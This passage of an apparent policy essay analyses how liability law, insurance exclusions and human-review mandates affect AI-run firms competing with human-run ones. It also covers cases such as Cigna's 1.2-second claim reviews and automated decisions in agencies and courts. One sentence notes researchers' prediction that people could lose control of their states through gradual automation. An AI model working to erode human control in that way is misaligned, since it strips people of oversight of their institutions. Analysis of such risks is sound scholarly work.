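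Suppose a company's work has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a precaution costing $50,000 a year would remove the danger. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, so Hand's test requires the precaution. A company with $20 million would take it, because it could be made to pay for the whole loss. A company with $1 million can lose only that much, so its expected liability is $10,000 a year and it saves $40,000 by skipping the precaution. It would need at least $5 million in assets for the precaution to be worthwhile.

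If both companies sell 10,000 units a year, the careful one spends $5 per unit on the precaution and the careless one expects to pay $1 per unit in damages. Liability then gives the careless company a $4 advantage per unit. If that company is AI-run and its careful rival is human-run, t in the survival condition is −4, and the law makes it harder for the human-run company to survive.

Strict liability can make the problem worse. Suppose the $50,000 precaution only reduces the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.4%. It is still worth taking, because it prevents $60,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the company must pay for an accident even if it took the precaution, so the precaution saves it an expected 0.6% of its assets. That exceeds $50,000 only if the company has more than about $8.3 million. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution owes nothing, so it saves the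 full 1%, which exceeds $50,000 once it has more than $5 million. A company with $6 million would therefore take the precaution under negligence but not under strict liability. Europe's stricter rule could make AI-run firms of that size less careful.

An AI-run firm that rents its computing power and has no office needs very little capital, and its owner could divide the business among many small companies so that an accident bankrupts only one of them. Human-run firms can have few assets too, but a physician or solicitor also risks losing their career, which bankruptcy can't prevent. A customer badly injured at Luna's shop, which belongs to a subsidiary of Andon Labs, might be able to collect little without also showing that the parent company was at fault.

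Shavell considered several remedies, and each has a weakness:

- The law can require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets. This excludes some that could afford the average cost of their accidents but not the largest possible one.
- It can require liability insurance. This works well if insurers can observe how careful a company is and adjust the premium. If they cannot, an insured company may take even less care, because it no longer risks its own assets.
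- It can make owners or other related companies pay. Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would go the other way and shield their owners.
- Regulators can require specific precautions, provided that they know which ones to require.
- Prosecutors can threaten prison. That may deter a human manager but not an AI one.

Shavell (2004) later concluded in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that a minimum asset requirement may be better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot observe how much care the insured takes. An AI-run firm might be easier to observe than a human-run one, because its system can record every decision and an insurer can test it on thousands of simulated cases. But the test results may no longer apply once a developer updates the model.

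### How many insurers exclude AI?

Ordinary liability policies did not mention AI, so companies were often insured for its mistakes by default. Insurers have begun to change this. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, published forms that exclude claims connected with generative AI. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, which includes defamation.

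Reports of how widely insurers use these exclusions can mislead. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 of them for general liability policies by mid-2026. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, attributes the same figure to Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance, but as the number already in force among 4,078 records of exclusions found in state filings up to 31 July. Those records covered several types of insurance, including umbrella and professional policies as well as general liability.

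The number of records also isn't the number of insurers or policies, since an insurer that files one form in 40 states would presumably create 40 records. Trades Coverage stands to gain if contractors worry about gaps in their insurance, but its figures come from public filings that others can check.

*Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, an article from Big “I”, an association of American insurance agents, gives a very similar figure with a different meaning again. It says that the data company Insuraviews examined 2,389 general liability filings for the first months of 2026. The article's figures for ten types of insurance add up to about 13,900, close to the roughly 15,000 exclusions of every kind that Insuraviews found, so the 2,389 seem to include exclusions for chemicals, war and other risks as well as AI.

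Two sources suggest that regulators seldom refuse insurers' requests for AI exclusions, but they give different approval rates. Insuraviews gives an approval rate of just over 41% and a rejection rate below 1%, which suggests that many requests were still pending. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report in The Information that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

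An approved exclusion may never appear in a customer's policy, because insurers often file a form to keep the option of using it later. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, reports that AIG told Illinois regulators it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion, and Bloomberg Law describes the use of AI exclusions so far as limited. The filings are therefore better evidence of what insurers fear than of how many companies have lost cover.

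### What insurers fear

Insurers can usually cope with human error because different people make different mistakes at different times. If thousands of firms rely on the same AI model, one fault could harm all their customers at once. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich, a managing director at the insurance broker Aon, believes the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not thousands of connected claims from one provider's error.

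Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely see more than 20, so it needs about $20 million in reserve. If a fault in a shared model would hit every firm in the same year, the average loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion in reserve. If holding reserves costs 5% a year, that adds $1,000 to each firm's annual premium when losses are independent and $50,000 when a shared fault would hit every firm at once.

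For a firm that sells 10,000 units a year, the extra premium comes to $4.90 per unit, far too little to close the $40 gap between the human-run and AI-run firms in the survival example. A refusal to insure matters more where companies must have insurance to operate, because an AI-run company that no insurer will cover cannot enter those markets. Solicitors in England, for example, need insurance by law, and many public agencies require it from building contractors.

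Some insurers sell AI cover, but only in limited amounts. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. That would be plenty for a clinic but very little for a large AI developer. Bloomberg Law reports that some of the new policies cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, or exclude systems that the customer cannot explain. An AI manager that handles whatever comes up might not qualify.

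The exclusions also affect human-run firms that use AI tools. Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job and could lose cover for a later claim about it. According to the insurance broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, an insurer might refuse to pay even if the builder's staff had checked and approved an AI-generated drawing. Only a firm that avoids generative AI can be sure that such a clause won't apply. An AI-run firm is more exposed because nearly all of its work involves AI, and its professional policy may not help either. *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*, in National Law Review, asks whether malpractice insurance would cover a mistake in which no human took part.

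The exclusions could also slow AI adoption at established companies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that firms will avoid AI if they cannot insure it. This seems most likely for companies with a lot to lose. A hospital with $500 million in assets has a strong reason to keep its physicians in charge if its insurer will not cover an AI. A startup with $1 million may use AI without insurance, unless the law or its customers require coverage.

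### When avoiding AI becomes negligent

Liability could eventually fall on people who refuse to use AI, because Hand's test applies to new precautions as well as old ones. Suppose an AI check costs $5 per scan and reduces the chance of missing a cancer from 0.2% to 0.1%, and a missed cancer causes $500,000 of harm. The check prevents $500 of expected harm for $5, so a clinic that refuses to buy it looks negligent.

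Physicians have more protection than other defendants because courts usually accept the profession's normal practice as the standard. But courts can overrule a profession, as they did with the tugs that had no radios. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not testing a woman in her early thirties for glaucoma. Eye doctors did not routinely test people under 40, since only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court still found negligence because the test was cheap and harmless and could have saved her sight. Few courts have followed the decision, but they could apply the same reasoning to a doctor who skipped a cheap and accurate AI check.

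The human-run clinic in the earlier example paid for four of its ten injuries. If courts held it responsible for seven because an AI check would have prevented them, its cost would rise from $40 to $70 per patient, above the AI-run clinic's $50. The clinic could avoid this increase by buying the AI check and keeping its physicians. Its liability would then depend on how courts treat a physician who disagrees with the AI.

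In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical case about a physician whose treatment had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician had either followed or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably for following it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and providing standard care did not similarly protect the physician.

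Michael Bernstein and colleagues found a stronger effect in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. 50% sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed, compared with 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The same change raised the share from 64% to 79% in a second case, about a missed cancer. But when the researchers also told participants how often the AI raised false alarms, support for the patient in the brain bleed case fell back to about 49%.

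These were online surveys, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case before they decide. Still, a physician who knew the results would have much the same reason as a cautious company board to follow the AI when in doubt. If the AI was wrong, the physician could point out that it had made the same mistake. Liability could therefore turn a physician's review into a formality, even at a clinic that wanted the physician to decide.

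In *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted that malpractice law would push hospitals to use machine diagnosis once it was clearly better than physicians' own. Hospitals would then see little reason to pay physicians to do the same work. With fewer physicians making diagnoses, it would be harder to notice the machine's mistakes or produce new data for training it. The three did not expect liability alone to keep physicians involved, so they proposed changing the law to require a physician's meaningful participation.

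## Legal requirements that a human make the decision

Legislators have begun to require human participation in insurance, employment and lending decisions, much as Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau proposed for medicine. These mandates still let an AI system run the rest of the business. How much they protect human-run competitors depends on how many decisions need a person and how long that person must spend on each.

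### From a right of appeal to a human decision

American laws and bills describe the human's role in many ways, including "oversight", "involvement" and "meaningful review". Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, sorts them by how much authority they give workers. For an AI-run competitor, the point at which a person has to step in matters more than how much authority workers have. The Washington and Texas examples here come from Khan.

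| Requirement | When a person must act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right to human review | After the AI has decided, and only if someone asks | UK data protection law, as reformed in 2025 |
| Ban on relying solely on AI | Before the decision, though the law may not define how much the person must do | California's 2026 law on firing and discipline |
| Human approval | Before the AI's decision takes effect | A 2026 Washington law under which a physician must review any algorithmic decision to deny a health benefit |
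| Human decision from the start | Throughout, because AI may not make the decision | A 2025 Texas law that bars insurers from using algorithms to deny health benefits |

### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or rejecting a job application can have such effects.

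The Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions to the regulation's ban: the person's consent, necessity for a contract and authorization by law. A company that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An AI-run online lender that can show it needs automated decisions to offer its loans may therefore use them, but it must let applicants ask for a human review.

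Under European regulators' guidelines, a company can't avoid the ban just by having an employee sign each decision. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

The EU's highest court closed a related loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it an unfavourable report. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, it explained its method only in broad terms. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated. An AI-run company therefore cannot escape Article 22 just by having a clerk follow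 a scoring system's output, though the court did not define how strong the reliance must be.

Earlier that year, Amsterdam's court of appeal had ruled on drivers whom Uber removed from its app for suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases. The court considered their involvement little more than symbolic and treated the removals as automated decisions.

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company may generally let AI alone make significant decisions if it tells people and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A stricter rule remains for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records. The act treats a decision as solely automated unless a human was meaningfully involved,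 so nominal sign-off does not count. Companies also have less reason to try it, since full automation is now usually lawful.

The change could greatly reduce an AI-run lender's costs. If the lender decides 100,000 applications a year and each human review costs £10, reviewing them all would cost £1 million a year. If only 1% of applicants ask for a review, the cost falls to £10,000.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

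The EU AI Act regulates the AI system as well as the decision. Its high-risk uses include hiring, managing workers, credit scoring and pricing health insurance. Developers must design systems for these uses so that people can understand, override and stop them. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These people must also be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

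For most of these uses, the law doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Remote biometric identification is an exception, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. One person could oversee a system that handles thousands of loan applications a day. If that person costs €80,000 a year and the system decides 200,000 applications, the requirement adds 40 cents to the cost of each.

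The duties for hiring, credit and similar uses were due to start in August 2026. Lawmakers have postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The EU's Platform Work Directive sets a stricter rule for people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law. Uber's software, for example, could still manage drivers' daily work but could not dismiss them.

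### California's rules for insurers and employers

Since January 2025, California has barred AI from denying, delaying or changing health care on the ground that it is not medically necessary. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make such a decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The insurer may still show the reviewer an AI recommendation first, so in practice the reviewer may simply approve it. A letter refusing a request must name the professional responsible, and the insurer must give the treating physician that person's direct phone number or extension.

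The restriction applies only to refusals, and an insurer's ordinary staff may approve a request. An AI-run insurer could automate much of the work on approvals and hire clinicians for the rest. Those physicians would also have different interests from a human-run insurer. The California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 physicians, sponsored the bill, according to the California State Senate, and the law protects physicians' authority over medical decisions whoever runs the insurer. The law also doesn't cover a large part of the market, because federal law generally stops states from regulating health plans that employers fund themselves.

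In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* explains that an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a human must corroborate the decision and the employer must notify the worker in writing. The employer may not use the system's output if the human cannot corroborate it. The law does not define "primarily", but once someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

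Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025, calling it "overly broad" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). That bill would also have covered hiring, promotions and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

Lawmakers also weakened SB 947 before it passed. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that they removed workers' right to sue under the act and its references to "deactivation", the closure of a worker's account on an app. An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, required the reviewer to investigate independently. The final version lets the reviewer use the same data as the AI. If an attendance system wrongly recorded someone as absent, a reviewer who looked only at its records would confirm the mistake.

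Luna's shop is in California, so the law will apply to it. If people at Andon Labs relied primarily on Luna's recommendation for a dismissal like the one in August 2026, they would have to corroborate it and send the required notice. If this took two hours and the reviewer earned $60 an hour, the law would add $120 to the cost of a dismissal, which is trivial for a business that dismisses one person a year.

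The penalty is $500 per violation. An employer who considered only that penalty would skip a check that costs $120 unless the state caught at least 24% of violations. The risk could be larger, because employees may try to bring claims under another California labour statute and public prosecutors can seek punitive damages. But an employer who fully obeys the law can still let AI manage the staff in every other way.

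### What review costs an AI-run rival

A reviewer paid $120 an hour costs $2 a minute, so a six-minute review adds $12 to the cost of a decision and a 1.2-second review adds 4 cents. In the earlier example, the AI-run firm had a unit cost of $60 and the human-run firm $100. If each unit needs one decision, the AI-run firm's unit cost rises to $72 with the longer review and to $60.04 with the shorter one.

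Even the six-minute review does not protect the human-run firm. The required review would have to take 20 minutes to close the $40 cost gap between the firms. If the AI-run firm's other costs fell to $42, the review would have to take 29 minutes, and if they fell to zero, 50 minutes.

The scope of the mandate matters as much as the length of the review. Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims, its AI proposes to refuse 100 of them, and 5% of the refused patients would ask for a human review:

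| Rule | Human time | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Review on request | 5 reviews of 6 minutes | 6 cents |
| Approval of refusals | 100 reviews of 6 minutes | $1.20 |
| Approval of every claim | 1,000 reviews of 6 minutes | $12 |
| Human decision on every claim | 1,000 decisions of 30 minutes | $60 |
| Nominal approval of every claim | 1,000 clicks of 1.2 seconds | 4 cents |

An insurer spends less on having a person nominally approve every claim decision than on proper reviews for the few patients who ask. If legislators require a human to decide every claim but do not enforce the rule, patients may get less human attention than under a weaker rule that requires human review only on request.

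### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Over two months in 2022, doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. The claims went through a review system called PxDx, which checks whether Cigna accepts the patient's diagnosis as a reason for the test or treatment. If it doesn't, a company doctor signs the refusal. A former Cigna doctor said that submitting a batch of 50 refusals took ten seconds.

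Reviewing 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. At six minutes each, it would take 30,000 hours, and the cost of paying a reviewer $120 an hour would rise from $12,000 to $3.6 million.

Genuine review might have changed which claims Cigna refused. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. Former executives said an ordinary refusal, in which a nurse and a physician examine the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, the reviews would have cost $5.3 million, and Cigna would have done better to pay for the tests, whereas at $12 each they would have cost about $214,000 and the refusals would still have been profitable.

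Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine procedures and that its reviews happen after treatment, so they do not deny anyone care. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, it also rejects the word "algorithm" (Cigna, 2025). PxDx is more than a decade old and far simpler than modern AI. Still, Cigna is a human-run company with licensed doctors, and according to its own records they had almost no time to disagree with the software. An AI-run insurer could hire doctors on the same terms.

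Patients have sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let some of them pursue a claim that the company had breached its fiduciary duty. Mondaq's *Federal Court Refuses to Dismiss Challenge* explains that their health plans required a "medical director" to decide whether care was necessary. This requirement gave the patients a basis for their claim under federal law.

It is hard for patients to prove how a company reached its decision. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the six patients could not pursue the claims about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a particular letter after every PxDx refusal and had not sent one to these three patients, who had no evidence to the contrary. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In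 Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the patients asked the court in October 2026 to let them represent a class of 3 million people.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

Cigna's doctors could hardly have caught many mistakes in 1.2 seconds, but people often review AI output badly even when they have enough time. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He compared them with the experimental evidence and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also warned that such policies help agencies defend a faulty algorithm, because they can point to the human who checks it. Green studied governments, but companies can use the same excuse.

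Several experiments have tested whether professionals notice when an AI is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

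Training people to use AI does not necessarily keep its errors from misleading them. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from a language model. The researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases for half of the physicians. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for physicians who were offered advice without these errors.

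Reviewers may also fail to correct discrimination, even though correcting it is one of the main reasons for requiring them. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed recommendations from a discriminatory system about as often as those from a system designed to be fair.

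People also make the opposite mistake of giving an AI's advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave 180 radiologists access to an AI system that was more accurate than about two-thirds of them. The radiologists' average performance did not improve, partly because they underweighted the AI's predictions. The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually assign a case to either the AI or a radiologist rather than both.

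A review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) may explain some of the difference. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. Human review may therefore work worst in markets where AI-run firms have the strongest advantage in quality.

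Most of these experiments used invented cases or unusually frequent errors, and a radiologist in a study does not risk a real patient's life. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that reviewers miss mistakes than of how many they miss at work. But real reviewers also face time pressure that most participants did not, which could make them miss more.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) blames poor legal design as much as human weakness for failures of human oversight. It describes a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators see that an algorithm lacks some human skill, so they add a human and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. But the human may be bored, rushed or unable to see the relevant information. The paper recommends regulating the whole system, including the software,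 the staffing and the organization, as regulators already do with railways and nuclear reactors.

They also distinguish nine jobs that a human in the loop might do, including correcting errors, justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility and slowing the process down. The "warm body" role serves only to preserve human employment, so a bored monitor in a driverless taxi could fill it and still be useless in an emergency.

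### Lobel's objection

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues in *The Law of AI for Good* (2023) that a right to a human decision can make people less safe. She thinks legislators compare AI with perfection instead of with the people who would otherwise decide. She proposes a right to an automated decision where the automated system is more accurate.

Even a careful reviewer could add more errors than they remove. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong. The reviewer corrects half of the mistakes but also wrongly changes 3% of the 960 correct decisions. That leaves 20 of the original mistakes and adds about 29 new ones, so errors rise from 40 to about 49.

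More generally, let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that the reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces errors only if

c × e > w × (1 − e).

If the reviewer catches half of the AI's mistakes and the AI's error rate is 4%, review reduces the total number of mistakes only if the reviewer wrongly changes fewer than about 2.1% of the AI's correct decisions. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, that limit falls to about 0.5%. A mandate that reduces mistakes today could therefore increase them in a few years, even if the reviewers stay equally good.

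Lobel's argument applies less to a rule like California's for insurers. Reviewers under that rule mainly check refusals, so their usual mistake would be to approve care the patient did not need. That costs the insurer money, and some unnecessary treatment is harmful, but wrongly refusing cancer treatment is usually much worse. The inequality counts every error equally, so a legislature may reasonably accept more errors in total to avoid the most serious ones.

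Other defences of human decisions do not depend on accuracy:

- **Accountability.** Someone should answer for a decision that changes another person's life. But a reviewer with little real control may end up taking the blame for the system. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash.
- **Dignity.** Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects Europe's rule to the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision. A more accurate machine does not answer this objection. But neither does a human who clicks "approve" without reading the file.
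- **The right to contest.** In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that people should be able to challenge an automated decision. Someone may know a fact that the system lacks, such as that a missed payment was the bank's own error.

The right to contest a decision seems the strongest of the three arguments, because it can improve accuracy as well as fairness. A reviewer who hears new evidence can do more than repeat the AI's work. But this argument supports only a right to human review, which is the cheapest mandate for an AI-run firm to satisfy. Dignity and accountability can justify requiring a human for more decisions, but an AI-run firm could satisfy both by hiring capable reviewers and giving them real authority. None of the three arguments justifies requiring people to run the rest of the company.

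### Making nominal sign-off expensive

A legal requirement that a human make the decision protects human-run firms on cost only if AI-run rivals have to pay people to do genuine work on it. Four features of the requirement would make it harder for those rivals to pay for a signature alone.

A minimum review time sets the cost directly. At $120 an hour, a six-minute minimum adds $12 to each decision. Compliance is easy to check from computer records, but a reviewer can leave a file open and do something else. The minimum also wastes time on simple cases.

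A caseload limit has much the same effect and lets reviewers spend more time on the cases that need it. A limit of 80 cases in an eight-hour day allows an average of six minutes per case. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or about 3,000 each working day. Under that limit, Cigna would have needed about 37 doctors to refuse that many. The limit has to apply to each person across all employers, or a reviewer could sign 80 cases a day for each of ten companies.

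Personal liability gives the reviewer a reason to refuse a job that allows only a few seconds per case, which is why Utah's promise not to discipline the named prescriber was valuable to Doctronic. However, reviewers who fear punishment may follow the AI whenever doing so protects them legally, and the studies of malpractice juries suggest this is in their interest. Khan describes a California bill, AB 2575, that would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. This is fair to workers who cannot control the system, but it removes a reason for them to refuse to approve cases they haven't properly reviewed.

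Audits of override rates can reveal reviewers who never disagree with the AI. If an AI system is wrong in 4% of cases and a competent reviewer catches half of the mistakes, the reviewer should overrule it in about 2% of cases. The chance that such a reviewer would find nothing to change in 500 cases is about 1 in 24,000, so an auditor who saw no overrides would have good reason to investigate. But requiring a particular override rate would be a mistake, because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random, and the right rate falls as the AI improves.

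Auditors can get better evidence of whether reviewers examine the files by planting cases with known errors, which a reviewer who just clicks through will miss. Airport security software already does this by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. If 2% of the cases are tests, they add about 2% to the cost of review, or 24 cents to a $12 decision.

The employer must also let reviewers use the time they have. Cigna gave its doctors monthly scorecards that showed how many PxDx cases they had cleared. According to Khan, an early version of another California bill, SB 1011, would have prohibited performance measures that push workers to accept an AI's recommendations. That version covered critical infrastructure, but the same prohibition would make sense for insurers.

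These safeguards can burden human-run firms too. A human-run insurer that uses AI to sort claims would have to keep the same records and hire the same reviewers, so those costs would not count towards t. A firm whose staff already spend half an hour on each case would meet a six-minute minimum at no extra cost. The mandate would protect that firm only until its customers could get an adequate decision elsewhere for the price of the AI and six minutes of someone's time.

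## Public agencies and courts: which decisions are reserved to officials

Public agencies usually hold a legal monopoly, so a taxpayer can't switch tax offices the way a patient who dislikes an insurer's decisions can sometimes switch insurers. Governments also rarely close agencies for being inefficient. An AI-run competitor therefore can't replace a tax office or a court by winning its customers.

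Officials will more likely hand decisions to software one kind at a time, while the agency keeps its name and powers. Tight budgets encourage this. Suppose an agency decides 500,000 applications a year at $80 each, and the legislature cuts its budget from $40 million to $30 million. The agency could leave 125,000 applicants waiting, or it could automate about 128,000 decisions at $2 each and make the rest by hand. A government can also hire a contractor whose AI does the work in the agency's name. Competition between states adds to the pressure, since a country with slow officials may fall behind one that automates. Some researchers predict that people will lose control of their states this way.

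### American officers and contractors

The US Constitution allows only the president, the courts and the heads of departments to appoint federal officers. The Supreme Court counts people as officers if they hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), it ruled that the in-house judges of the Securities and Exchange Commission, who had been selected by staff, met this test. One of them had fined an investment adviser, Raymond Lucia, $300,000 and barred him from the industry for life. The Supreme Court ordered a new hearing for Lucia before a different, properly appointed official.

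A program that fined people on its own authority would face the same objection. Appointing the program would probably not solve the problem, because officers must also swear an oath to support the Constitution.

But an officer can adopt someone else's recommendation. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld an arrangement under which a private company projects how much money a telephone subsidy programme will need, because the Federal Communications Commission keeps the final say. The company's projections take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days. American courts also seldom ask how much thought an official gave to a decision. In 1941 the Supreme Court criticized lawyers for questioning the secretary of agriculture about how closely he had studied the record before he set fees at a stockyard. It would therefore be hard to show that an officer had signed AI recommendations without reading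 them.

A separate rule limits what contractors may do. A 1998 statute defines an "inherently governmental" function as one so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. Examples include prosecuting crimes, commanding troops and awarding government contracts. The definition normally excludes gathering information and giving advice, so a contractor's AI could assess every bid for a contract and recommend a winner, as long as a federal employee made the award. Because the rule is about contractors, it also does little to stop an agency from using its own software.

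### Germany's limit on discretion

Since 2017, Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgment. Under this rule, a program can calculate a fee from a fixed table, but an official must decide whether to order the demolition of an illegal building, because the law lets officials weigh the circumstances.

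This protects official judgment better than a signature requirement would, because it applies to the work itself. But the limit is in an ordinary statute, so other statutes can depart from it. The social security code already permits automated decisions when there is no reason for an official to handle the case, and it does not expressly exclude discretionary decisions. The tax code has a similar rule, and taxpayers can ask for an official's attention by filling in a special field on their return.

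Germany's constitution offers a vaguer safeguard. It requires that, "as a rule", members of the public service exercise state authority on a permanent basis, so it allows exceptions.

### Must a decision involve a mind?

Australian judges found a similar limit in the meaning of the word "decision". In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million in tax debt, including about A$335,000 in interest, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). An official used a computer template to send him a letter offering to accept about A$839,000 by a certain date. The letter said this sum included the interest. Pintarich borrowed the money from a bank and paid, but the tax office later said it had never agreed to waive the interest.

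The two judges in the majority sided with the tax office. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), they held that a valid decision required both a mental process and an outward act expressing its result. The official had not considered whether to waive the interest, so the letter was not a decision. Justice Kerr dissented. In a passage quoted by Huggins (2021), he observed that complex decisions without human mental processes were "rapidly becoming unexceptional". Pintarich tried to take the case to the High Court but failed, according to Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*.

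Because the ruling required a human mind to make a decision, the tax office could disown a letter from its own computer after the citizen had relied on it. The ruling also makes it risky for an agency to let software decide without Parliament's permission, because people could argue that the results have no legal force.

### How one clause removes the requirement

Australia's Parliament can permit automated decisions with a deeming clause, which treats a computer's output as an official's decision. Social security law has allowed computers to make decisions since 2001. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) reports 46 instances of Australian statutes that authorize automated decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) describes the usual wording, under which a computer's decision is taken "to be made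 by the nominated person", such as a minister or agency head.

Since the Second World War, British and Australian courts have treated many decisions by civil servants as decisions of their minister, who may never have seen the file. Deeming clauses extend this from human subordinates to software. They also give a citizen who objects to a decision someone to sue. Australia's constitution guarantees the High Court's power to review the acts of an "officer of the Commonwealth", a term that is hard to apply to a computer.

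A law passed in August 2026 on the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities, goes further. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) says that a computer's action will count "for all purposes" as that of the agency's chief executive. The automation may include exercising discretion, making evaluative judgments and forming "a state of mind". Parliament can therefore do away with the mental process that the judges required in *Pintarich* by passing a single subsection with an ordinary majority.

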